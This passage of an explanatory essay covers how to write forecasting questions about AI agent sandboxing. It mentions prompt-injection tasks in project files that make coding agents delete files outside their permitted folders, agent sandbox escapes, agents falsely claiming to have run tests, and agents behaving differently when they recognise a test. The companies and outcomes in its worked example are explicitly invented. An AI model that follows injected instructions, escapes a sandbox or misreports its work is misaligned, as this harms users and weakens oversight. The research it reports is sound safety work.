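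"Significantly reorganizes" needed a definition as well, since a new leader, a merger with another team or the loss of half the staff could each qualify. A question about a company's sandbox could become ambiguous in the same way if the company renames the product, merges it with another or withdraws it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Gil argues that some ambiguity can help when a precise rule is likely to miss the point of a question, provided that forecasters trust the person who resolves it. This discretion works best when most people would agree on the spirit of the question, but Manifold's traders did not agree on what would count as a breakthrough in alignment.

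### A named source that never confirms

Even a question that names an official source can be ambiguous, because the source may refuse to comment. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department told the exchange that it would make no statement about the missile and North Korean airspace, and the market resolved No.

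Traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost money because the department did not confirm it. The market's forecasts had still been useful, because traders had assumed that the department would confirm a launch. If they had expected it not to, they would have lowered the price, and the public would have learned more about the department's press policy than about whether North Korea would launch.

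Questions about AI companies can fail in the same way. "Will Anthropic confirm that an agent escaped its sandbox in 2027?" could resolve No even if outside researchers had documented an escape in detail. A fallback clause would help, such as "If the company has neither confirmed nor denied a report within 30 days, a published technical analysis by the affected organization will be sufficient."

### Outcomes that forecasters can change

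Gil also recounts a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in one week. The exchange subtracted the account's tweet total at the start of the week from its total at the end, so deleting old tweets lowered the answer. During a live stream, someone tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, and he then deleted many of them. At least one trader made $30,000 and at least one lost $15,000. If the exchange had counted new tweets as they appeared, the deletions would not have affected the answer.

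An AI company's employees could influence a question about its sandbox even more easily. If the question counts escapes *disclosed* by 31 December, someone who has bet on a low number only needs to delay a report until January. The writer can instead count escapes that happened by 31 December and became public by the following June. That makes a short delay useless, though a company can still hide an escape entirely. The rules should also bar anyone who can affect the outcome from betting on it.

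Rewards for predicting annulment can backfire too. Augur, a blockchain-based prediction market, lets traders buy contracts that pay out if a question turns out to be invalid. Traders can profit by finding faulty wording early, and others can see from a contract's high price that the wording is faulty. But scammers profited on an older version of Augur by deliberately creating invalid questions.

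## Writing the criteria and settling the answer

Suppose an outside laboratory has agreed to attack a company's sandbox 3,000 times, and someone wants a forecast of the result. "Will the sandbox hold?" is a reasonable draft title, but it leaves many decisions open. These are easiest to make in a fixed order, because each one narrows the options for the next.

### From terms to title

The writer defines the terms first. Metaculus tells writers not to worry about being too pedantic in their definitions, and recommends examples. For a question about sandboxing, the writer could define an "escape" as any case where a process started by the agent reads or changes a file, or opens a connection, in violation of the sandbox's settings. Changing a file outside the project folder would then count, but uploading a project file to an approved server would not.

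Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has reviewers check whether a question is about what the resolution source will publish or about the true answer, for which the source is only evidence. Unless the writer stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes the question is about the true answer. The two would differ if a laboratory reported no escapes but its published logs showed three.

A writer who wants the true answer should also name and rank backup sources. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an experiment with AI traders in which a market on AI model rankings had to be dropped. Leaderboards such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis can disagree on the same day, so the outcome depended on which one the market's operator chose.

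Metaculus also warns against criteria that depend on someone using particular words. One of its bad examples is "When will the losing candidate concede?" in the 2020 US presidential election, because a politician under pressure may choose vague words. A company could likewise describe an escape as "unexpected network activity", so the criteria should describe the event itself and not depend on the company's wording.

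The criteria should also specify the versions of the tasks, the AI judge and the sandbox. If the judge is a commercial model, its developer may later withdraw it. The criteria can name a replacement for that case and require the tester to rejudge all the saved outputs with it, so that the same judge scores both groups.

Unlikely cases are hard for one person to think of. Before opening the question, the writer can invent ten awkward outcomes, such as the attackers crashing the sandbox without getting out, or getting out by using an employee's password. The writer can then ask several people or AI models to resolve the question for each outcome from the text. If the answers differ, the criteria need another sentence to cover that case.

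Metaculus asks for absolute dates, since a reader ten years later may not know when "the next five years" began. The sandbox question needs one date for the end of the attacks and a later one for publication. Forecasting should stop before the attacks start, or people who hear early results will have an advantage. When nobody knows the starting date in advance, as with a rocket launch, Metaculus recommends closing the question retroactively, at a time before the process began. The criteria should annul the question if the laboratory publishes nothing, so that forecasters can judge the sandbox without having to predict whether the laboratory will publish on time.

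The title is best written last because it should match the scope of the criteria, and many people will see only the title and a percentage. "Will the sandbox hold?" is too broad. "Will an agent escape Company A's sandbox in Laboratory B's 2027 test?" is duller but accurate. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once forecasting has begun, because people have already answered the old version.

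### When tight criteria miss the point

Most of these steps give up some relevance to gain rigor, the trade-off Tetlock described. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasting tournaments can score predictions of a pandemic's death toll but not predictions of how many lives a policy would save.

One remedy is to ask several narrow questions about a broad subject. Nobody could settle "Will the US decline as a world power?", so Metaculus suggests asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking by economic output, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether US public debt will exceed 200% of output. Any one of these could happen for reasons that have little to do with decline, but decline would be a much more likely explanation if all three happened.

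A writer can instead leave a term loosely defined and trust the resolver to interpret it. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list by the research firm Arb, includes a question on whether interpretability methods alone, which study a model's internal workings, will successfully predict that a large AI model misbehaves. Inspecting the model's neurons would count as interpretability, running the model to see what it does would not, and a "resolution council" would decide the cases in between.

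Loose wording lets a question cover methods invented after it was written, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the research results. Strict wording is better for a sandbox test that ends in three months, because little will change in that time. A question that stays open for ten years probably needs to leave the council some discretion.

### How often questions and answers go wrong

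In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools, and were evaluating their own system.

The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Only drafts with the top rating on all three went forward, and about 11% were left after duplicates were removed.

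Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand.

| | In the sample of 100 | Estimated rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulment | 3 | 3.9% (1.1–8.4%) |
| Errors by the AI resolver | 4 | 4.9% (1.6–9.8%) |
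| Needed annulments that the AI resolver missed | 2 of 3 | – |
| Average time to resolve a question by hand | 13 minutes | – |

(The estimated rates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the researchers began by treating every possible rate as equally likely. This gives 4/102 and 5/102.)

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. That is about twice the apparent failure rate of the machine-written questions, but it is inside their interval, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the machine-written questions because they all ran for less than three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear. The machine-written questions mostly concerned events in the news, such as regulation, US politics, markets, diplomacy and court cases, and none of the 12 topic groups was about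 AI.

Three questions needed annulment, all because data was missing. A US government shutdown halted the collection of one figure, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required data. A question writer can often catch the second problem by looking up last year's figure in the named source.

The AI resolver made four errors. It gave two wrong answers, one in each direction, and failed to annul two questions it should have. Without the tiebreaker, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources.

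The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. They got it wrong because finding no news about such additions doesn't show that there were none. An AI agent's escape from a company's sandbox could be at least as obscure, so an AI resolver that searches the news will tend to report that no escape occurred.

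A resolver's false alarms distort results for rare events, just as an AI judge's do, and they also change what forecasters should answer. If an incident has a 1% chance of happening, and the resolver catches every real incident but also reports an incident in 2% of the cases where none happened, the best forecast that the question will resolve "yes" is about 3%.

Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always No. A question about a safety commitment, such as "Will the company release its promised sandbox this quarter?", may therefore be too easy.

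### Choosing a resolver

Only Metaculus staff can resolve its questions, though they can rely on what a third party publishes. Staff at the prediction exchange Kalshi check the source named in the rules and send ambiguous cases to a committee. Staff are usually neutral, but they can't see a company's logs and they have little time. The 13 minutes in the FutureSearch test is already close to Metaculus's limit of about 15, even though the expert had AI assistance and the events were public. Some questions took up to 55 minutes. A question writer can save them time by naming the exact table or figure that contains the answer.

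*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how Polymarket, another prediction market, settles questions using a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5% of answers, and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on those. Voters who choose the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens, so they have a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win, even when the evidence supports a different one.

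*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether five AI models could reproduce the results of 259 of these disputes. They did so approximately, with clear differences between models. But the models were scored against the vote, so a model got credit for agreeing with a mistaken vote.

AI systems can resolve thousands of questions cheaply. Kota gave three models the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared several ways of combining their answers:

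| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate between the models | About 76% |
| Only questions where all three agreed with high confidence (47% of the total) | 97.9% |

Voting helped little because the models often made the same mistakes. Debate made things worse because models that were confidently wrong persuaded models that had been right. The models were fairly weak and had one fixed set of search results per question, so current agents that can search for themselves should do better, as FutureSearch's did. The last row is probably the most useful result because it suggests that AI systems could settle the clear questions and leave the rest to people. People may often have to settle questions about a developer's sandbox, since accuracy on questions about companies stayed below 67% with every method.

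Expert panels can judge things that no source publishes. In 2019 a group of volunteers with technical knowledge formed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council to do this, and *AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a similar council throughout. One of its questions is when an AI model will score 95% on RobustBench, a leaderboard for models that withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The question resolves when somebody builds a model that could reach that score, even if nobody submits it. If the leaderboard closes, the council makes its best guess. These rules keep the question from resolving No only because of a lack of interest. The criteria should name the panel's members and replacements, and state what happens if the panel is evenly split.

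The developer has the best evidence but also the largest stake in the answer, so it makes sense for the developer to supply the logs and an outsider to apply the criteria, after choosing at random which sessions to inspect. If the developer chooses the sessions, the outsider can confirm only that those sessions were harmless.

### People who can change the outcome

A resolver should not forecast on the question, and neither should anyone at the laboratory running the attacks. The company's own engineers are a harder case because they have useful knowledge but can also decide the result, for example by fixing the sandbox the night before the test. Hanson advises organizers of decision markets to let insiders trade because they know the most, which is good advice when insiders can only reveal information. For the engineers, the organizer could instead collect forecasts separately, without paying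 for accuracy, and publish them beside the others.

Strangers can also interfere with the outcome. Metaculus asks writers to imagine stakes high enough that someone would act to change the answer. It generally rejects a question if that act would be illegal or harmful, but makes exceptions for questions of wide public interest. With the question "Will an agent from Company A break into another company's systems?", someone could win by helping the agent break in. The laboratory's test avoids this problem because its attacks are authorized and harm no outsiders.

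Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A 60% chance that a named sandbox will fail might attract attackers, or it might persuade the company to repair the sandbox and so make the forecast wrong. Metaculus weighs these effects, and the danger of revealing harmful facts such as an unfixed flaw, against the value of the question. Its rules also cover private questions.

### When nobody will observe the answer

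"How many harmful actions did sandboxing prevent in 2027?" has a true answer that nobody will ever see. Organizers can still reward forecasters, but they have to compare the forecasts with something else. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of doing this and finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak". Four approaches are most relevant to safety measures:

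| Method | What it rewards | When that differs from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a random sample of claims | Agreeing with the judge | The judge makes a mistake |
| Predicting a panel's later view | Agreeing with the panel | The panel is biased, divided or badly informed |
| Reciprocal scoring | Matching another group's median forecast | Somebody knows something that the other group doesn't |
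| Self-resolving market | Matching the last forecast | Everyone relies on the same mistaken source |

Judging a sample of the claims is the option closest to ordinary forecasting. Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 100 claims about safety measures, and an expert investigates five of them, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. Each forecast has a 5% chance of being scored, so its expected reward is 5% of what it would be if the expert checked everything. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which forecast is best, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Dynomight's proposal to run five of 100 possible trials relies on this principle, which also works with an expert who spends a day on each claim. However, the expected rewards may be too small to motivate much research unless the organizer raises the payments.

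### The dispute over the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at that time, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute reported in November 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

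In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%.

Two people could give the same answer to LEAP's question while holding very different views about AI:

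- Ana thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the whole panel will recognize it if it happens and nobody will choose it otherwise. Ana expects an average share of 23%.
- Ben thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance. Ben expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

Bouchard also gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all or nearly none will say so, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should supposedly answer 100%. That is the best answer if the penalty is the size of the error, but if the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the expected share, 51%. A predicted share can therefore equal a probability, but only with the right scoring rule and a panel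 that is sure to be unanimous and correct. A panel judging whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid" is unlikely to be unanimous or correct.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question by saying that asking about the panel's view gives the Institute something to score and reward, but agreed that the report should have described each scenario as the "best matching" one. By early December the Institute had corrected the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario.

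The same mistake would be easy to make with the question "What share of a panel will say in 2030 that sandboxing at least halved harmful actions?" An organizer who wants to know what forecasters believe can also ask for their own probability that sandboxing had this effect, leave it unscored, and report it separately from their forecast of the panel's answer.

Bouchard also mentions a 2023 survey by the Institute that shows how much the form of an answer can matter when the risk is low. When respondents were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they were asked for a "1 in X" chance, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Anyone comparing two surveys about rare sandbox failures should check that both used the same answer format.

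### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score forecasts about 2030 without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups, and reward each person for giving a forecast close to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to look carefully for the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

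The method lets organizers ask directly about a policy's effect. To avoid the confounding that affects conditional questions, Karger and colleagues ask for the outcome without the policy, then for the outcome if the government introduces it immediately and everything else stays the same. Forecasters don't have to consider what the policy's adoption reveals about the circumstances, because in the scenario it isn't a response to them. A question about sandboxing could use the same wording.

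In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts whose answers could be checked. Those rewarded for matching a group of superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching real outcomes, and both did better than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann points out that this was an easier test than the method's usual form. Participants probably trusted the superforecasters to be close to the truth, which they might not have done with a group of people like themselves.

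In the second study, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects. Similar medians show that the teams could predict each other, but both teams could still have been wrong.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could answer zero without doing any research, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does serious research, they have to do it too to match the third's answer.

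When forecasters are scored on how well they predict another team's forecasts, private information is the biggest problem for questions about AI companies. Suppose one forecaster finds an obscure article, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. But if an engineer knows about a secret flaw in a company's sandbox, outsiders have almost no chance of finding out, and the engineer will score better by ignoring it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends this kind of scoring for judging ways to reduce catastrophic risks. Such scoring seems best suited to interventions whose evidence is public.

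### Markets that resolve themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that uses its own last forecast as the answer. People forecast one at a time, and each can see all earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast toward the final one.

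If the forecast was p, someone changes it to q, and the last forecast is r, that person earns

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains about 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses about the same amount if it ends at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so if nobody moves the forecast from its starting value, the market pays only the flat fee to the last few people.

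The last forecaster has seen the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster does best by reporting honestly when everyone else does. The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given the true answer. Evidence about a company's safety measures is often not independent, because most people get it from the same company report. If the report overstates how well a sandbox works, the last forecast will be too high, and the market will reward everyone who moved their forecast toward it.

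Lehmann describes a prediction market that psychologists ran on the results of a large replication project. The replications were taking too long, so the organizers settled the market at its final prices, which they hadn't planned to do. No participant objected. But the traders had expected real results when they made their forecasts, so this case doesn't show how people behave when they know that only other people's opinions will count.

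In an experiment with a simpler scheme, participants received a signal, reported it, and were paid according to how their report compared with someone else's. Over repeated rounds they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group on a fixed payment was more truthful. Lehmann notes that honesty took no effort in that game, whereas forecasting requires research, so a fixed payment might work less well for forecasts. But if a few experts who know each other are estimating the effect of a safety measure, a fixed payment and published reasoning may be safer than a reward for agreement.

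## A worked set of questions about sandboxing

The four questions here are illustrations, and nobody has posted them. Company A, Laboratory B and Company C are invented, but the benchmarks and their published results are real.

This set starts from a weak draft question, "Will sandboxing reduce AI agent misbehavior by 2028?" FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* warns against unclear trigger events and missing deadlines. The draft names no event that would settle it, and "by 2028" could mean before that year begins or before it ends.

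### Repairing the draft one change at a time

Naming a product turns the question into "Will Codex's sandbox reduce misbehavior by 2028?" The choice of product matters because sandboxes differ so much. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents with their built-in security settings on and off, using the same model throughout. In one set of tasks, project files contained instructions that would make the agent change or delete files outside the permitted folders. The attack succeeded in all 40 runs with Codex's file limits off and in none with them on. With Claude Code, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs either way. The question about Codex can be answered, but its answer would not apply to Claude Code.

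The question "Will Codex misbehave less with its sandbox on than off?" adds the counterfactual. It also requires an experiment rather than data from ordinary use, because hardly anyone runs the same task with and without the sandbox to compare the results.

"Misbehave" still needs a definition that a program can check. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 tasks in which a coding agent can do harm, for example by leaking a planted password or deleting protected files. Programs inspect the files, logs and server records afterward, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended. The researchers ran Codex with its own sandbox switched off, so the comparison only lacks runs with the sandbox on. A definition based on these tasks would miss any harm they don't cover, and would count some that no sandbox could stop, such as the agent falsely claiming that it ran the tests.

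All 212 tasks contain either a harmful request or misleading material. Someone who wants to know what agents do without such prompting could use *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead. Of its 716 tasks, 186 contain no malicious instruction. On these tasks, 13 models still did harm in 68% of runs, excluding runs in which they simply failed.

The next change is to freeze the tasks, the grading programs, the Codex version and the model. Later corrections to a grader can change the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that SABER's grader raised false alarms, for example by counting a search for the name of a file-copying command as use of that command. The paper's corrections lowered one agent's harm rate from 22.9% to 19.7%. A frozen grader keeps its mistakes, but nobody can correct them selectively after seeing the result. An open model such as Qwen3.8-27B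 is easier to freeze than a commercial one because the laboratory can keep its own copy, but the result will be less relevant to people who use Codex with OpenAI's models.

One fewer harmful run would be enough to count as "less", so the draft question also needs to specify the size of the reduction. It could ask "Will the sandbox at least halve harmful runs?", but a result can fall very close to that threshold. Across the four agents whose file limits Zhu and colleagues could switch on and off, successful attacks fell from 152 of 160 runs without the limits to 75 with them, a risk ratio of 0.49. Two more successes with the limits on would have changed the answer to No. The combined ratio also doesn't describe any of the four agents, since attacks on two of them fell to zero and attacks on the other two hardly changed. Asking for the risk ratio for one agent avoids both problems, but the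 forecast can then no longer be summarized as a single percentage.

A sandbox can also prevent harm by blocking actions that harmless tasks need. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a strict sandbox on a small set of tasks they had written. Harmful runs fell from 12 of 36 to none, but successful runs on harmless tasks fell from 24 of 24 to 12 of 24, because the other 12 needed the network. V3AST-Bench pairs each risky task with a harmless one that requires similar work, so a laboratory can use it to measure this loss too.

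However, the benchmark normally scores only the tasks whose twin the agent completes in all four runs. The agent would fail more twins with the network off, so the two harm rates would cover different tasks. Scoring all 212 tasks in both groups solves this, but it gives the agent credit for harm it avoided only because it couldn't do the task.

The last change replaces "by 2028" with exact dates and a rule for missing results. Together, the changes narrow a claim about all agents everywhere to a question about one release in one laboratory. Three further questions cover some of what the narrower question leaves out.

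### The finished questions

Forecasting on all the questions opens on 11 January 2027 and closes on 31 January. A renamed product still counts as the same product. Corrections published after a question's last date don't change its answer.

> **Question 1. What will the risk ratio be when Laboratory B tests Codex's sandbox in 2027?**
>
> Laboratory B will run each of the 212 risk tasks in V3AST-Bench eight times with Codex 0.146.0 and the model Qwen3.8-27B, four times with the sandbox on and four times with it off. The sandbox is on under the setting "workspace-write" with network access disabled, and off under "danger-full-access". The agent never asks for approval in either group, and nothing else differs. The answer is the share of runs that cause verified harm with the sandbox on, divided by the same share with it off, to two decimal places. All 212 tasks count in both groups.
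>
> - Source: Laboratory B's results for every run, including the harmless twins, published by 30 September 2027.
> - Substitute source: the first report by anyone outside OpenAI, published by 31 December 2027, of the same comparison with the same tasks, release and model.
> - Dates: Laboratory B saves the tasks and grading programs on 31 January 2027 and does all runs between 1 February and 30 June.
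> - The question is annulled if neither source appears in time, if more than 2% of the runs in either group have no verdict, or if no run without the sandbox causes harm.

The 2% limit exists because missing verdicts can hide a large effect. In a follow-up experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, errors by an AI judge left 12 of 80 runs without a score. In one setup, four of the eight scored runs were harmful, but another four runs had no score, so as many as eight of the setup's 12 runs could have been harmful.

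Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B in an unsandboxed Codex did harm at least once in four runs on 51.9% of the tasks they scored. Wu and colleagues note that most harms in the two benchmarks they used, SABER and one of their own, involve no request to leave the project workspace. If V3AST-Bench is similar, a ratio near zero is unlikely. With the twins, the experiment needs about 3,400 runs, which would take only roughly a day with eight running at once, at the benchmark's median of three minutes per run.

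**Question 2. Will anyone else publish a large with-and-without test of a coding agent's sandbox in 2027?** This resolves Yes if a public report that first appears between 1 February and 31 December 2027 gives harm rates for Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or GitHub Copilot with the agent's own file limits, network limits or both switched on, and again with them switched off. Both groups must use the same model and the same set of at least 100 distinct tasks. No author may work for the agent's developer, and the developer may not have paid for the test. Laboratory B's test does not count. Otherwise this resolves No. The source is the report itself, or an archived copy if the report is no longer online. The question is annulled only if all five agents cease to exist before 1 July 2027.

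If this question didn't require at least 100 tasks, its answer would be close to certain. Zhu and colleagues published such a comparison in October 2026, but only four of their tasks tested file limits and only two tested network limits. Singh and Srinivasa published their own small set of tasks in November.

> **Question 3. Will Company A report at least a halving of harmful actions after turning on its sandbox by default?** Company A plans to make this change to its coding agent on 1 June 2027. The question resolves Yes if its reported rate of completed harmful actions per 100,000 tasks for July to September 2027 is no more than half its rate for February to April 2027, and No otherwise. Both rates must use the same definition and judge, and must cover all users, including those who switch the sandbox off. The source is Company A's safety report or, failing that, a report by an outside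 auditor who has seen the same logs. Either report must appear by 31 December 2027. The question is annulled if Company A does not make the change between 1 May and 30 June 2027, or if neither source gives two comparable rates in time.

The rates cover all users because careful people may be more likely to leave the sandbox on. Company A may also be more willing to publish good news than bad, so the forecast applies only to cases where someone reports results.

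Questions 4a and 4b have the same wording: **"Will Company C's coding agent cause a reportable incident between July 2027 and June 2028?"** Question 4a applies if Company C's public documentation on 30 June 2027 lists the agent's sandbox as on by default. Otherwise, 4b applies. The question that does not apply is annulled, and both are annulled if Company C withdraws its agent before July 2027. A reportable incident is one in which the agent, without permission, enters another organization's computers or deletes or discloses its data. The question resolves Yes if at least one such incident begins in the period and, by 30 September 2028, Company C or the affected organization has publicly confirmed it. As a substitute source, an entry in METR's list *Documented AI agent incidents*, as it stands on that date, also counts. Otherwise the question resolves No. **The forecasts are correlational,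 so the gap between them is not an estimate of what the sandbox does.**

"Reportable" has its own definition here because companies' legal reports are mostly confidential. The METR list cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is public, so a resolver can check it even if both organizations stay silent.

### Six events that could upset them

| Event | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Questions 4a and 4b |
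|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's owners withdraw it | Laboratory B uses its saved copy | Other tasks can still qualify | No effect | No effect |
| The developer renames the product | No effect, since the release is fixed | The renamed agent counts | The renamed agent counts | The renamed agent counts |
| The result falls on the threshold | No threshold to fall on | Exactly 100 tasks is enough for Yes | Exactly half is Yes | One incident is enough for Yes |
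| Only the developer reports | Annul, since OpenAI's own test is not a substitute | No | Resolve on Company A's figures | Company C's confirmation is enough for Yes |
| Models recognize the test | Resolve as usual, but the ratio may mislead | No effect on the answer | Little effect, since the tasks are real work | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Sandboxing becomes universal | No effect, since the old release has an off switch | No, unless a listed agent still has an off switch | Annul if Company A made its change before May 2027 | Annul 4b, which leaves 4a with no comparison |

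An annulment rule can't handle models that recognize the test, because the experiment still produces a ratio. Singapore AISI (2026), a government institute that tests AI, noticed "simulation-aware behavior" in agents during a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart. Feng and colleagues point out that this could bias the result in either direction. An agent that expects a grade for finishing tasks may take more risks, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse harmless work. Laboratory B could publish how often the model mentions a test in each group. If the model mentions one much more often with the sandbox on, readers shouldn't attribute the whole difference to the barrier.

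Sandboxing is not yet universal. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of 11 coding agents, lists Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in. But Zhu and colleagues found no supported way to disable the file limits in Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, so they could test those agents only with the limits on. Attacks still succeeded in 95% and 90% of the runs, respectively, but without a comparison group, these results can't show whether the limits helped at all. Question 1 avoids this problem by using an old release, though its answer will matter less as people stop using that release.

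### Reading invented answers together

Suppose the forecasts and outcomes are as follows.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk ratio in Laboratory B's test | 0.80 (80% range 0.55–0.95) | 0.72 |
| 2. Another large test | 35% | No |
| 3. Reported halving at Company A | 60% | Yes, from 40 to 18 per 100,000 tasks |
| 4a. Incident, if the sandbox is on by default | 12% | No |
| 4b. Incident, if it is not | 8% | Annulled |

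In Laboratory B's test, 305 of 848 runs caused harm without the sandbox and 220 of 848 did with it. A reader can conclude that the sandbox prevented about 28% of the harmful runs on these tasks, with this model and this release, but not that it prevents 28% of harm in real use, where the mix of tasks is different.

The results on the harmless twins are less welcome. Suppose the agent completed the twins of 150 tasks every time, in both groups, but failed each of the other 62 at least once, mostly with the sandbox on.

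| Tasks | Harmful runs without the sandbox | Harmful runs with it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with twins always completed | 200 of 600 | 180 of 600 | 0.90 |
| 62 others | 105 of 248 | 40 of 248 | 0.38 |
| All 212 | 305 of 848 | 220 of 848 | 0.72 |

About three quarters of the reduction (65 of 85 runs) came from tasks the agent could no longer do reliably. On tasks it could still do reliably, the sandbox prevented only a tenth of the harm. For a company whose agents need the network, 0.90 is a more relevant figure than 0.72.

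Question 2 resolved No because nobody else published a test of similar size to Laboratory B's. This is not evidence against sandboxing.

Company A's 55% fall in completed harmful actions looks better than the laboratory's result. Suppose the company also released a new model in July, and its report lists attempts as well as completed actions. Attempts fell from 100 to 60 per 100,000 tasks, and the share that succeeded fell from 40% to 30%. If attempts had stayed at 100, completed harmful actions would have fallen only from 40 to 30, a ratio of 0.75. This is close to the laboratory's 0.72, which is mildly encouraging. But the new model may have attempted things that are easier to block, and the sandbox may itself have discouraged some attempts. Reported harm therefore more than halved, but these figures don't establish that the sandbox caused a fall that large.

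Forecasters gave an incident a 12% chance if Company C turned the sandbox on and an 8% chance if it didn't. They may have expected Company C to turn it on only after a scare, so these forecasts don't necessarily show that a sandbox makes incidents more likely. Company C did turn it on and had no confirmed or listed incident, which forecasters had given an 88% chance in that case.

The safety manager in an earlier example started out 50% sure that sandboxing at least halves harmful actions by coding agents in real work. She had planned to drop to 30% if a controlled test did not show a halving, and 0.72 falls short of one. For Company A, she thinks a reported halving has a 70% chance if the larger claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, since so much else changes in a few months. Its Yes therefore raises her from 30% to

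(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 38%.

If she gives Company C's year without incidents a 90% chance when the claim is true and 88% when it is false, that year raises her probability that the claim is true by only about half a percentage point. The Yes on question 3 sounds most like the original claim, but it changed her estimate less than half as much as the laboratory's result did. She would learn more by paying for another day of runs with a newer model than by waiting for another year without incidents.
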